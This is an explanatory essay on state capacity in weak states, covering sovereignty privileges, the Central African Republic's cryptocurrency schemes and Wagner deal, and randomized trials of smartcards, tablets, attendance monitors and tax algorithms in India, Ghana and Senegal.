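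African governments had good reason to keep recognizing one another. Most ruled several ethnic groups inside borders that colonial powers had drawn, and many feared that a region would secede. A government that recognized a breakaway region next door might encourage one at home.

Recognition can matter more than control of territory. In 1992 an American federal court ruled that Liberian rebels lacked standing to bring a case, although they held most of the country.

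*"Assisting" the Global Poor*, by the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2003), describes two powers that international recognition gives to whoever holds office. The resource privilege is the legal power to sell a country's natural resources so that the buyer owns them everywhere in the world. Pogge notes that someone who buys goods from a gang that has overpowered a warehouse's guards does not become their owner, whereas foreign courts and police will protect the title of someone who buys oil from a group that has overpowered an elected government. The borrowing privilege is the power to take on debts that later governments must repay. A new government that refuses to pay its predecessor's debts loses access to credit, so refusals are rare. Pogge's later talk, *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources* (2006), adds privileges concerning treaties and arms.

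Nigeria is his main case. When he wrote, it produced about 2 million barrels of oil a day, which brought in $10 to $20 billion a year, a quarter to a half of GDP. Military rulers had governed the country for 28 of the previous 32 years. They could use the oil money to buy weapons and pay soldiers whatever the population thought of them, and could borrow against future sales. By 1998 Nigeria's foreign debt had reached 79 percent of its national product. Congo's stood at 232 percent in 1997, the year President Mobutu Sese Seko lost power.

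Pogge argues that the two privileges also encourage coups, since anyone who seizes the capital gets them. He cites a regression by economists Ricky Lam and Leonard Wantchekon, in which each extra percentage point of GDP from natural resources lowered a democracy's chance of surviving by half a point. The link is plausible, but the regression can't isolate the effect of the privileges because, as Pogge notes, it doesn't examine how the result depends on the rules that grant them.

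The privileges also limit the leader. An elected Nigerian president can sign the oil contracts alone but cannot freely decide who benefits from them. Pogge expects that if a president tried to spend all the oil money on the population, army officers would remove him to get their share back.

Recognition also gives a leader something to distribute inside the country. Englebert (2009), in *Africa*, calls it legal command, the power to order people about through laws and decrees. A bankrupt president can still make a provincial ally governor. The governor can demand fees for permits, and a policeman under him can fine drivers. Englebert argues that because legal command comes from recognition by other states, it survives when the state can no longer carry out any policy. People with even a small share of it, down to court clerks and teachers, have a reason to keep the state in existence. Englebert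 also describes William Reno's finding that warlords in mining areas often stay attached to the official government because foreign firms prefer to deal with a sovereign state.

A leader's legal authority may survive the state's collapse, but the rights it confers can lose value. Suppose a gold deposit would earn a company $100 million after ordinary costs. If companies expect the license to last, they will bid close to that amount. If they see a 40 percent chance that rebels or a new government will take the mine before it earns anything, and guards cost $25 million, they will bid at most $35 million (0.6 × 100 − 25). With a higher risk or a smaller deposit, nobody may bid. The right to borrow is likewise worth little to a government that no bank will lend to.

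In *Sovereignty as Concession*, Niang (2026) questions whether weak states are the right starting point. She argues that a legal and economic system built up over more than a century has taken sovereignty away from African states, and that their weakness is not a failure to reach some universal standard. If she is right, the rules that let a president sell a mine also help keep his tax office weak, so his ability to make the sale may be a poor measure of his power.

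### Signed and delivered in the Central African Republic

Faustin-Archange Touadéra, president of the Central African Republic since 2016, has used these powers unusually often. The country is very poor, with a GDP per head of $467, and its government has long struggled to control territory outside the capital, Bangui. The fullest account, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Behind the Blockchain* (2025), relies on public records and cryptocurrency transactions because few insiders dared to talk.

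| What the government signed or announced | What followed |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin as legal tender, April 2022 | Parliament revoked the status in March 2023 |
| Sango Coin, July 2022, with a target of 210 million tokens sold in a year | Buyers took about 10 percent, for less than €2 million |
| Passports for $60,000, e-residency for $6,000 and land for $10,000, all through cryptocurrency | The Constitutional Court ruled against the sales in August 2022 |
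| A "crypto city" and a "crypto island" in Bangui | Nobody built them |
| A decree offering 1,700 hectares of land for digital tokens, May 2025 | Buyers had taken 122 of 5,900 plots by November 2025, for about $38,000 |
| Mining and logging access for Russia's Wagner Group | Wagner's fighters helped keep Touadéra in power and occupied mining sites |

Central Banking's *Central African Republic makes cryptocurrency legal tender* reports that the national assembly passed the bitcoin law unanimously, and Touadéra signed it the next day. But only 15.7 percent of the population had electricity and fewer than 40 percent had a mobile subscription, so most people could not have used bitcoin. The country shares a central bank with five others, and Central Banking's *Central African Republic launches crypto asset* reports that the bank objected to the law. The regional banking commission warned that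 the law broke the country's treaty obligations. Under pressure from the regional monetary union, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, parliament made accepting cryptocurrency voluntary.

Sango Coin was a digital token that the government sold mainly to foreigners. It did not depend on citizens having electricity, but buyers had to trust the state to keep its promises for years. To get a passport, a buyer had to hold $60,000 worth of tokens for five years, and land required holding tokens for ten. The Constitutional Court issued its ruling within two months of the launch. The government said the ruling did not affect the cryptocurrency law, but that would have done little to reassure a careful investor.

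In July 2023 parliament passed another law, which let investors obtain mining titles, farmland and forests through digital tokens. The Global Initiative thinks it appears to breach the court's ruling. That month a referendum removed the limit on presidential terms and weakened the court, so Touadéra gained despotic power. But investors still had little reason to trust him. Under the law, buyers who left land undeveloped for five to seven years could lose it, but the Global Initiative thinks the state was too weak to enforce this. It is also unclear whether the digital certificates for the plots on sale since 2025 would hold up in an ownership dispute.

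A measure that a leader signs may make someone rich even if it brings the treasury very little. In February 2025 Touadéra announced a second token, $CAR. Minutes before the launch, its anonymous developer bought 79 percent of the tokens for about $16,600. The token's total market value briefly passed $900 million, then fell by more than three-quarters. A small group of traders made large profits. The Global Initiative found no evidence that any revenue from the token had entered the national budget, and public data were not enough to establish whether the developer or the traders had ties to the president's circle.

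The agreement with Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, brought Touadéra far more than the tokens did. He needed armed protection during the disputed election of 2020–2021, when a rebel coalition attempted a coup in Bangui. Wagner's fighters played a decisive part in keeping him in office, then spent three years fighting the rebels alongside the national army and local militias. Wagner had enough men to hold its mines itself, while a foreigner who bought a plot of land with $CAR had to trust the state to protect it.

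### Hiring capacity from abroad

A leader can increase a weak state's capacity for one task by signing an agreement to hire foreign fighters. President Touadéra of the Central African Republic could invite in a foreign force, though he could not have trained his own army in a few months. Getting Russian money into the country was harder. According to minutes of an October 2017 meeting in Russia, published by the news site Mondafrique, the country's banks sent all transfers through accounts in France, which blocked payments from the Russian side. The two delegations agreed that Russia could send cash by private jet.

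Earlier rulers had also turned to foreign powers for military help. Jackson and Rosberg recount how rebels based in Angola invaded Zaire's copper-rich Shaba province in 1977 and again in 1978. Mobutu's army could not stop them, so he called on Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States. In 1981 the government of The Gambia asked Senegal for troops when part of its own field force rebelled. In each case, the recognized government could ask for help openly, while a rebel leader would have needed a foreign power willing to break international rules.

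Outside help can have serious drawbacks, however. The Gambia's government felt so insecure afterward that it agreed to join a confederation with Senegal. Hired forces also pursue their own aims. The United Nations warned that the campaign by Wagner, the army and the militias, which included mass killings, might involve war crimes. A president whose own army is weaker than his protectors may be unable to make them stop or leave.

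Foreign firms can also do civilian work. In the late 1990s Mozambique hired Crown Agents, a British company, to run its customs service, and customs revenue rose. Customs suits this arrangement because goods pass through a few ports and border posts. A contractor collecting property tax from every house would need as many local collectors as the government does and would start with the same incomplete register.

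### Well-run agencies in weak states

Some weak states have one or two agencies that work well, and a leader can give them the tasks that matter most to him. Angola's state oil company, Sonangol, dealt competently with foreign oil companies throughout a civil war that lasted until 2002, while most of the public administration did not function. The political scientist Ricardo Soares de Oliveira has described how it served the presidency as well as the industry. Unlike other agencies, it had well-paid specialists and a steady income in dollars.

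Rulers who fear strong agencies may find a state oil company less threatening. It does not have officials in every district who could build a following, and it brings in money that the ruler can use against rivals. But its small staff also limits what he can do with it. A few hundred engineers and accountants can negotiate offshore contracts, but they can't staff the country's schools. If he moves the best of them to the education ministry, he may weaken the oil company without noticeably improving the schools. The differences among Nigerian agencies suggest that a leader can gain something by choosing carefully which agency does a job, but only when a capable agency is large enough to do it.

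### Orders that destroy

Dismantling something should take less capacity than building it. Collecting a property tax requires officials to complete every step from registering properties to receiving payment, but the president can end the tax by stopping just one, for example by dissolving the office that keeps the register.

Jackson and Rosberg cite Idi Amin's government in Uganda as one whose rule was so arbitrary and abusive that it failed to exercise control. Yet in August 1972 Amin gave the country's Asian residents 90 days to leave, and tens of thousands did. Many owned shops and factories in the towns, so soldiers and officials knew where to find them. The government then handed out the businesses, often to soldiers and supporters, and many soon failed. Amin could drive the owners out with a decree and the threat of violence, but keeping the businesses going would have taken stock,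 credit and people who knew the trade.

Some kinds of harm need a lot of state capacity. It is harder for a ruler to subdue a region he can't control than to persecute people he can find. The campaign in the Central African Republic lasted three years and relied on foreign mercenaries because the fighting covered a large area where the state had little reach.

General Raoul Cédras ousted Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. Much of the damage that followed came from foreign sanctions, which crippled the economy. The coup that led to them took a small number of soldiers and almost no administrative capacity. The case also shows how much the powers of signature depend on recognition by other governments. Cédras held the capital, but other governments continued to recognize Aristide, so control of the country did not bring Cédras the privileges that Pogge describes.

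### Do leaders change economic growth?

If a leader can sell mines and start disasters without much administrative help, a change of leader might show up in the growth of the whole economy. But comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading, because growth also affects who rules. For example, coups are less likely when the economy is doing well. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths is unrelated to the economy. Its data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and include 57 such deaths with enough growth data to study.

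For each death, they compare average growth in the years before with average growth in the years after. The two averages will usually differ even if leaders make no difference, because growth is erratic. In that case, the variance of the difference is

2σ²/T

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth and T is the number of years in each average. Suppose σ is 5 percentage points and T is 5. Luck alone then produces a typical difference of √(2 × 25/5) ≈ 3.2 points. If leaders also matter, and their effects on yearly growth have a standard deviation of θ, the variance becomes

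2σ²/T + 2θ²

as long as a good leader is no more likely than a bad one to have a good successor. With θ at 1.5 points, the typical difference rises to √(10 + 4.5) ≈ 3.8 points. Nobody could tell 3.2 from 3.8 by looking at one death, but 57 deaths together can reveal a gap of that size.

Jones and Olken find that growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain. They estimate θ at 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16 percent larger than it would have been under an average leader (1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16).

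The effect appeared in autocracies and seemed strongest where no parties or legislature could contest the leader's rule. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies, but only 22 of the leaders ran democracies, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

Leaders had substantial effects on monetary policy, while the evidence for effects on fiscal and trade policy was ambiguous at best. This partly fits the idea that state capacity limits leaders, since a handful of people can devalue a currency but raising taxes requires a tax office. Trade policy fits less well, because a small committee can also change a tariff.

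Identifying which leaders made the difference is much harder. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimates the contribution of each leader since 1950 to economic growth. Of about 650 who served at least three years and had complete growth data, only around 45 had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the largest positive contribution, and Cédras the most significant negative one. These estimates are not causal in the way the evidence from deaths is, because the accidental timing that deaths provide is not available for every leader.

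Average growth during a leader's time in office is a less accurate estimate of the leader's effect than simply assuming the effect is zero. In their simulations, Easterly and Pennings assume standard deviations of 1.5 points for leaders' effects, 1 point for lasting differences between countries, and 5 points for yearly luck. For a leader who serves five years, average growth therefore typically misses the true effect by √(1² + 5²/5) ≈ 2.4 points, while a guess of zero typically misses by only 1.5. Easterly and Pennings use a better method, which accounts for growth under the country's other leaders and shrinks the average roughly sixfold. A leader whose country grew 3 points faster than its region would get credit for about half a point.

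Easterly and Pennings agree that leaders' effects vary more in autocracies. But growth there is also more erratic, so autocrats are no more likely than democratic leaders to have an effect that can be distinguished from chance. Foreign donors who back a strongman because his economy is booming may well be rewarding him for growth that was due to luck.

Jones and Olken's comparison of autocracies and democracies is about despotic power, because it sorts countries by how much institutions restrain the leader. Autocracies include both strong and weak states. To learn whether leaders matter less when state capacity is low, researchers would have to divide the autocracies by state capacity. The study covers 57 leader deaths in all, so each group would contain few.

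## What earlier digital tools did for weak administrations

A leader who wants to do more than grant mining concessions and devalue the currency has to build state capacity, which usually takes years of hiring and record-keeping. Governments have tried to speed this up with fingerprint readers, phones and tablets that do part of an official's work or check whether he does it. Several governments let economists randomly choose which areas or staff got the devices first, so there is fairly good evidence of what the devices changed.

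### Paying workers without going through village officials

India's rural employment scheme entitles every rural household to 100 days of paid work a year. In Andhra Pradesh, a field assistant recorded who had worked, and the state sent the wages through district and subdistrict offices to workers' post office accounts. Many workers, especially those who could not read, left their passbooks with the field assistant, who withdrew the cash in bulk and handed it out. This let him steal. If a woman had earned 100 rupees, he could report 150 and pay her 90, taking 50 from the taxpayer and 10 from her. He could also claim wages for people who had not worked.

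Under a new payment system, he no longer handled the cash. The state hired banks, whose contractors recruited a woman in each village to pay the wages. Workers gave their fingerprints and received a smartcard. To collect her pay, a worker put the card into a device that scanned one of her fingers, chosen at random, and compared the print with the record on the card. If the prints matched, she got her cash and a printed receipt. The system also paid pensions to old, widowed and disabled people.

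*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) tested the cards in eight districts with about 19 million rural residents. A lottery assigned 112 subdistricts to get the cards first and 45 others to wait more than two years. The table compares the two groups in 2012, using surveys of nearly 9,000 households and the government's own payment records.

| | Without smartcards | Change with smartcards |
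|---|---|---|
| Time spent collecting a wage payment | 112 minutes | −22 minutes |
| Wait between work and pay | 34 days | −5.8 to −10 days |
| Wage money that never reached workers | about 31% | −12.7 points |
| Pension money that never reached pensioners | about 6% | −2.8 points |
| Households that had worked for the scheme | 42% | +7.1 points |

Households earned 24 percent more from the employment scheme although the government spent no more on it, so the extra money must have come from what officials had been taking. More households also found work, probably because field assistants could no longer pocket wages for invented work and so had a reason to get real work done. Across the eight districts, about $38.5 million more a year reached workers, while the banks' commission on wage payments cost $4 million.

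People may misremember their wages or lie about them to protect an official. Enumerators also made surprise visits to worksites, and they counted 39 percent more workers in the smartcard areas than in the others. That difference is too imprecise to prove much by itself, but it agrees with what households reported.

The system produced these gains even though it handled only about half of payments after two years. In villages that had switched, workers without a card saved as much time as workers with one, so the faster service probably came from moving the payment point into the village. Theft fell only among households with a card, which suggests that the fingerprints helped reduce it. However, this comparison was not randomized, and it counts nonexistent households as households without a card. Every rupee paid to a nonexistent household is stolen, so the comparison may exaggerate the fingerprints'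 effect.

Local officials resisted the cards, and some tried to influence who got the job of paying out the money. At first, the state's leaders heard about the cards from officials who were losing money because of them, and who passed on many more bad stories than good ones. The state government nearly scrapped the system in 2013, but kept it partly because Muralidharan and colleagues could show that 90 percent of the workers who had used it preferred it to the old one.

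### Identity checks that turn away eligible people

Andhra Pradesh did not require fingerprints. Workers and pensioners without a card could still collect their money against a paper list, which left room for fake names. Muralidharan and colleagues first saw this as a loophole, but later thought it was probably why the cards did not cut off people who were entitled to the money.

Suppose a pension list has 900 real people and 100 fake ones, and each receives $3 a month. A compulsory fingerprint check stops all the payments to fake pensioners and saves $300 a month. If the fingerprint reader fails to recognize 5 percent of the real pensioners, perhaps because their fingertips are worn, 45 of them lose their pensions and the government saves another $135. Its accounts show a monthly saving of $435, but not that almost a third of it came from people who should have been paid.

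The same three economists later ran a trial in Jharkhand, where the state required people to prove their identity with a fingerprint when they collected subsidized food. The requirement alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. A fingerprint proves who came to the shop but not how much rice they received, so it cannot stop a shopkeeper from giving real customers less than they are owed. People who had not linked an identity number to their ration card received less food than before.

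Officials in Jharkhand then began using the recorded sales to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and sent that much less in the next delivery. Less grain went missing after that, but households also received less. Although the state had penalized the right shops, it could not stop shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain from passing the shortage on to their customers.

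### Helping tax collectors find the houses

Local governments in Ghana struggled to find taxpayers. Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues surveyed all 216 of them for *Technology and Tax Capacity* (2022) and found that only 27 percent of properties in the average district had a number on a named street. Collectors delivered 43 percent of property tax bills, and owners paid 30 percent of those delivered, so owners paid about 13 percent of all bills.

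One local government agreed to a trial. Each collector received a randomly assigned area and bills with a total value similar to the other collectors'. Some collectors, also chosen at random, got a tablet with a map showing each property's location. The trial covered 8,120 homes and businesses, according to J-PAL's *Improving local tax collection through technology in Ghana*. J-PAL is a research center that organizes and funds randomized trials, including most of those in this section.

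Collectors with tablets delivered 27 percent more bills and collected 103 percent more tax, or about 60 percent more for each bill delivered (2.03/1.27 ≈ 1.60). This suggests that the tablets helped with more than delivery.

Dzansi and colleagues think the collectors with tablets did better because of how they used their time. They spent less of it looking for houses and more of it talking to owners, and over the campaign they learned who had the money to pay and went back to those people. Household surveys showed no change in how likely people thought enforcement was, which suggests that residents didn't pay because the tablets made the tax office look more powerful. Lower morale among the collectors without tablets doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since they reported similar hours and job satisfaction.

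In a model of how collectors divide their time, collectors with tablets raise 46 percent more tax if they keep the same schedule and 77 percent more if they can rearrange it. The larger increase accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the extra deliveries and the extra revenue in the trial, and the rest remains unexplained.

The tablets may also have helped collectors take bribes. Dzansi and colleagues report that bribes "if anything" increased in the areas with tablets. *The promise and pitfall of technology*, a summary from the International Growth Centre (IGC), which helped fund the study, makes the stronger claim that the tablets seem to have given collectors more bargaining power, especially over poorer households. By contrast, an earlier, smaller pilot raised collections by 75 percent, apparently in part because less money leaked away, according to the IGC's *Technology and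 local tax capacity*.

The later result is more believable because the trial was larger, though still tentative. It also resembles what happened in Kananga, where city chiefs used their knowledge of their neighbors to collect more tax but also took more bribes. A collector who knows which households have cash can use that knowledge to collect taxes or bribes, and the tablet did not monitor him.

### Clocks for nurses and fingerprints for doctors

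Several Indian health departments used devices to check on their own staff. On average, a missed day costs an employee

d × s × F

where d is the chance that somebody records the absence, s is the chance that a superior acts on the record, and F is the penalty. For the teacher who could earn $5 by skipping school, d was 0.02 and s was 0.25, so the penalty had to exceed $1,000. A clock that records every absence raises d to 1, and a penalty of just over $20 is enough. But if the ministry never acts on the records, s is zero and no penalty is large enough, however good the clock.

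Something similar happened in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan. Village health posts there were closed more than half the time, mostly because the nurse was absent. In early 2006 the district administration let a local charity, Seva Mandir, install time-stamping machines in randomly chosen posts. On monitored days, a nurse had to sign and stamp a register three times. If she missed more than half of those days in a month, she would lose pay for each absence. If she did so in a second month, the government would suspend her.

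Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, measured the result with surprise visits. At posts with a single nurse, the machines operated on Mondays. Between May and October 2006, these nurses were present on 59 percent of Mondays if they had a machine and 30 percent if they did not. The size of this gap is uncertain because visits to the posts without machines began only in September. The gap across all days of the week was almost as large and was estimated more precisely. From November to June, both groups were present on 43 percent of Mondays. By July 2007, the nurses with machines were present on about a quarter of Mondays, less often than those without.

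Over this period, the charity's records showed more "exempt days", on which a nurse had official work elsewhere, and more days with a broken machine, but no rise in unexcused absences. Some machines looked as if they had been thrown against a wall. A nurse whose machine had failed did not have to stamp until she met the charity's staff to replace it, and the staff found it harder and harder to meet her.

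Only the larger clinics that supervised the nurses could approve exempt days. The number of official meetings had not increased, but nurses reported more surveys and vaccination work in the villages, where nobody could check on them. When Banerjee and colleagues asked the clinics for their lists of exemptions, the clinics refused. The supervisors were either giving out excuses or accepting invented ones, and very few nurses lost pay.

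The head of the district had proposed penalizing absence, and his health officials could not easily refuse. But they also had to face the nurses every day, so they granted exemptions. This let them obey him on paper, and since nobody had broken a rule, he had no grounds for disciplining anyone. Patients put little pressure on the officials either. Most had given up on the public clinics, and the number of patients did not rise even while the nurses were turning up.

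Seva Mandir had already tried a similar system on teachers in its own schools, where 40 percent had been absent. It tied their pay to recorded attendance, and absence fell by half. The teachers' jobs differed from the nurses' in other ways, but the same charity monitored both groups. It could decide which teachers got paid, but it could only report on the nurses to the government.

Karnataka, a better-off state, tried a more advanced device. Doctors there were present in the government's rural health centers only 36 percent of the time, and rarely took formal leave. In 2010 the state designed a system that had all staff give a thumbprint at the start and end of the day. A cell phone sent the data to a central office, which was supposed to deduct absences from each person's leave. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna 2017) reports on a trial in which 140 of 322 health centers,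 chosen at random, got the thumbprint readers.

Staff presence rose by 14.7 percent overall, entirely because nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians came more often. Doctors' attendance did not improve. Even so, the share of babies with a low birth weight fell by 4.6 percentage points, perhaps because nurses had more time for pregnant women. There were also signs of new abuses. Women paid more for deliveries, and fewer knew what benefits the state owed them for giving birth in a clinic.

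The state had accurate attendance data but did not use it to deduct leave. Subdistrict officials approved most of the exemptions that doctors asked for. They thought it normal for a doctor to be present about half the time, and their rankings of their health centers had nothing to do with attendance. The state government held video conferences to urge them to enforce the rules, but absence did not change.

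They had a reason to be lenient with doctors, who could earn more in private practice. Too few doctors were willing to live in the countryside, and many rural posts were already vacant. A doctor who is present 36 percent of the time still treats some patients, so a penalty that drives him out makes the service worse. Nurses had fewer attractive jobs elsewhere, so the state could be stricter with them. But they too became less satisfied with their jobs, and fewer nurses and technicians applied to move to health centers with thumbprint readers. J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* reports that the state later dropped its plan to extend the system.

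### Who acts on the information

Payment cards helped in Andhra Pradesh because the money no longer passed through the people who had been stealing it. No superior had to read a report or punish anyone. In Ghana, collectors whose job was to bring in money received the information and used it themselves. The clocks in Udaipur only produced records, which changed nothing once superiors excused the nurses. These cases suggest that a device raises capacity if it bypasses an obstructive official or informs someone who is willing to act.

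Blaming a scheme's failure on unwillingness to act is circular if the failure is the only evidence of unwillingness. A fair test has to identify willingness separately from the result, and a trial in Pakistan comes close to doing this. Inspectors of rural clinics there switched from paper forms to a smartphone app. J-PAL's *The Evidence Effect* reports that doctors' absence fell, and that it fell most where health officials were under less political pressure to protect the doctors. The app was the same everywhere, so the difference probably came from how free officials were to act on its reports.

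Indian tax officials received a machine-learning tool for finding fake companies, and 53 percent of the firms it picked turned out to be fake, compared with 38 percent of those picked by the usual method. J-PAL's *AI for social good* says the officials canceled no more registrations than before, partly because they lacked the capacity to enforce the rules.

Karnataka's nurses fit less well, because they came to work more often even though the state seldom penalized anyone. They may have expected to be penalized. A nurse decides whether to stay at home based on the value of s she expects, and a new thumbprint reader might make punishment seem likely for a while. The warning letters in Kananga probably worked the same way.

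A trial in the Indian state of Telangana found that officials delivered payments more reliably when they expected to be checked. The state was giving nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers, or roughly $170 each. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that officials in randomly chosen areas learned that callers would phone farmers to ask about their payments. In those areas, the number of farmers who did not get their money fell by 7.8 percent. If one farmer in six would otherwise have gone without, about 13 more in every thousand received their payment. The gain was small, but phone calls are cheap and the state did not have to replace any officials.

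Phone calls are unusually well suited to checking whether officials delivered a payment. A farmer knows whether the money arrived and has no reason to cover for an official who failed to deliver it. The official cannot break the phone or exempt himself from the check. Delivering a payment is also a program in Pritchett and Woolcock's sense, so one simple question covers most of what the state wants to know. A patient could tell a caller whether the nurse was at the clinic, but would find it much harder to judge whether the treatment was right.

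Monitoring by superiors can work too. In Paraguay, phones with GPS let supervisors see where agricultural advisers went and how long they stayed, and the advisers visited significantly more farmers. In India, an app that helped officials trace late wage payments shortened the delays, especially where they had been worst. J-PAL describes both as successes, and in both cases the supervisors seem to have wanted the information.

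Jharkhand does not fit this account well, because the state acted on its records and poor households still lost food. Besides being willing to act, the state needed a way to tell whether a shopkeeper was dishonest or a customer's fingerprint would not scan, and a way to hold dishonest shopkeepers accountable.

### Do willing governments make the tools look better?

A government has to agree to a trial, and those that agree may be unusually keen or able. Suppose a tool would raise tax collections by 40 percent in the one state out of four where senior officials would support it, and do nothing in the others. If only the supportive states agree to a trial, economists will measure a gain of 40 percent, while the average across all states would be 10 percent.

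The smartcard results are open to this objection. Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many other Indian states and put a great deal of money and political effort into the cards. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, a summary for a general audience by the economists who ran the trial, says that "others may struggle to follow its lead." The timing also helped, because the state had begun introducing the cards in 2006 and had solved the main problems elsewhere before it restarted the work with new banks in the trial districts in 2010. A state starting from nothing would probably make slower progress in the first few years.

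Ghana's result comes from one local government that was willing to work with researchers and had property locations to load onto the tablets. Only 15 percent of the country's districts had an electronic property database. The others would have to map their properties first, which takes staff and money that many lack.

But the hosts of the failed trials were also willing. Karnataka designed its own thumbprint system and intended to extend it across the state, and the head of Udaipur district backed the fines for nurses. A senior official usually agrees to the trial, but the outcome depends on people several levels below. Selection for willing hosts therefore guarantees some enthusiasm among senior officials but doesn't guarantee that their staff will cooperate.

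The smartcard estimates also include places where the rollout failed, because Muralidharan and colleagues compared every subdistrict that was due to get the cards with every one that was not, whether or not the cards ever arrived. The average effect is therefore smaller than it would be in villages with a working system. The researchers add that the cards might have a larger effect in a place where officials steal more, if it could run them at all, but they do not claim to know whether the overall effect there would be larger or smaller.

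The trials probably overstate the gains for the weakest states. The smartcards depended on banks and contractors that could put a trained woman with cash and a working device in each of thousands of villages. The government of the Central African Republic, which has trouble holding territory outside its capital, could not count on having such banks and contractors. It might still copy the phone calls to check on any payments it makes in places with mobile coverage.

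The length of a trial matters as much as its host. If Banerjee and colleagues had stopped after six months, they would have reported that time clocks could nearly double nurses' attendance. In Karnataka the effect held steady for ten months, then weakened after the official who introduced the system left his post and the researchers became less involved in running it. His successors each stayed only briefly and did not treat the system as a priority.

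## Which limits artificial intelligence could lift

Karnataka's thumbprint readers recorded when doctors came to work, but officials still had to make every decision about the doctors. Artificial intelligence (AI) can take over some of the decision-making. In machine learning, a computer uses past cases to make predictions about new ones, such as which tax returns are false. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also read a letter of complaint and draft a reply.

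How much AI adds to state capacity depends on the job it does. It can advise officials, for example by ranking tax returns from most to least suspicious. It can also monitor them, for example by flagging an auditor who clears every firm he visits. An AI agent carries out a series of steps itself. It could read a tax return, write to the firm for missing invoices, compare them with bank records and issue a bill. Advice and monitoring change nothing unless somebody acts on them. An agent depends less on willing officials, but it can work only with the records and computer systems the state has, and people still have to pay the bills it sends.

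### What AI could take over

| Limit | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Find houses in satellite images, estimate their value, match records from different offices | Facts that nobody has recorded, such as who owns an inherited house |
| Staff time and skill | Process claims, draft letters, advise nurses and teachers | Giving injections, repairing pumps, managing a classroom |
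| Monitoring | Compare thousands of reports and pick out the odd ones | Superiors who excuse their staff |
| Enforcement | Track unpaid bills, send warnings, prepare court papers | Judges, police and the will to act against powerful people |
| Reach | Advise and pay people by phone | Roads, people without phones, territory that rebels hold |

The limits interact, so those that remain restrict what AI can gain by lifting others. The president in the earlier example collects her property tax from 21 percent of houses. If AI raised the share of houses on her register from 60 to 95 percent, and the share of those that collectors reach from 70 to 90 percent, but still only half the owners they reached paid, she would collect from 43 percent of houses (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5). Even with a perfect register and perfect delivery, she could not collect from more than 50 percent.

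In Kananga, collectors had already visited every house, and by far the largest obstacle was getting owners to pay, so a better map would have added little.

A government can also use records to enforce taxes. Where people keep their money in bank or mobile-money accounts, it can order the account provider to deduct unpaid tax, and an AI agent could prepare millions of these orders. This would not work on a street trader who keeps her savings in cash, and the president may not want to use it against friends, even though it would work on them.

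### What a house in Dakar is worth

Senegal taxes property according to the yearly rent it could earn, which officials used to estimate by looking at the building and talking to the occupants. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, tested whether an algorithm could do better during a property census in Dakar between 2021 and 2023. The census randomly divided 94 neighborhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. Officials used their own judgment in one group, while in the other an algorithm combined satellite images with features that officials recorded on site. A second algorithm, run on the same neighborhoods, used only location and built area, without any input from officials.

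They compared each set of estimates with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 of the properties. The algorithm that used officials' notes had an average error 45 percent smaller than that of officials using their own judgment. The algorithm without the notes was more accurate, with an error 56 percent smaller than the officials', because officials often recorded features wrongly.

Officials made their worst mistakes on expensive houses. Under the law, the most valuable fifth of properties should have been taxed at 8.6 percent of rental value, but officials' estimates produced an effective rate of 1.7 percent, lower than the 3.8 percent on the cheapest fifth. Using the algorithm without officials' notes raised the rate on the top fifth to 6.6 percent.

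Knebelmann and colleagues found that ignorance explains officials' low valuations of rich people's houses better than corruption does. They showed officials photographs of houses in an exercise where nobody could gain from a low figure, and the officials undervalued the expensive ones just as they did in the field. Most of the problem was missing knowledge, which software can supply, whereas officials who were selling low valuations would have had a reason to fight the algorithm.

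The algorithm learned from the same assessors who judged it, which could have given it an advantage over the officials. To check, the researchers tested it on properties it had not learned from, and trained another version on values from household surveys. The algorithm still beat the officials in both cases. The officials did better on the cheapest fifth of properties, where the algorithm was more likely to set the value too high.

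The algorithm raised the total amount assessed by 68 percent, but the treasury, a separate agency, has to deliver the bills and collect the money. In the study areas, only about 9 percent of owners had been paying property tax.

### Which firms to audit

In another experiment with Senegal's tax administration, officials did better than an algorithm at choosing firms to audit. Inspectors chose half of the firms in the yearly audit program and a risk score was used to choose the other half, according to *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025). The score ranked firms by warning signs, such as a mismatch between a firm's tax return and its customs records. The audit records come from 2018 to 2020 (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*), so the experiment provides no direct evidence about newer AI.

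Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the formula had chosen. Those audits detected 47 percent less evasion, cost more for what they found and did not reduce corruption. What appears to be an earlier version of the abstract by Bachas and colleagues also reports less detected evasion but puts the shortfall at 89 percent, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how it is measured.

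Some of the shortfall may have come from audits that inspectors never carried out. Suppose inspectors carry out 60 of every 100 audits they choose themselves and 43 of every 100 that the formula chooses. If both kinds of audit uncover the same amount on average, the formula's list yields 28 percent less than the inspectors' list (17/60). The rest of the shortfall would have to come from a worse choice of firms.

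The IGC considers the skipped audits the main bottleneck, which would mean the problem is mostly getting inspectors to follow the list. But Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They point to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the poor data as reasons. For example, an inspector may know that a firm's owner has just built a hotel, which no tax file records.

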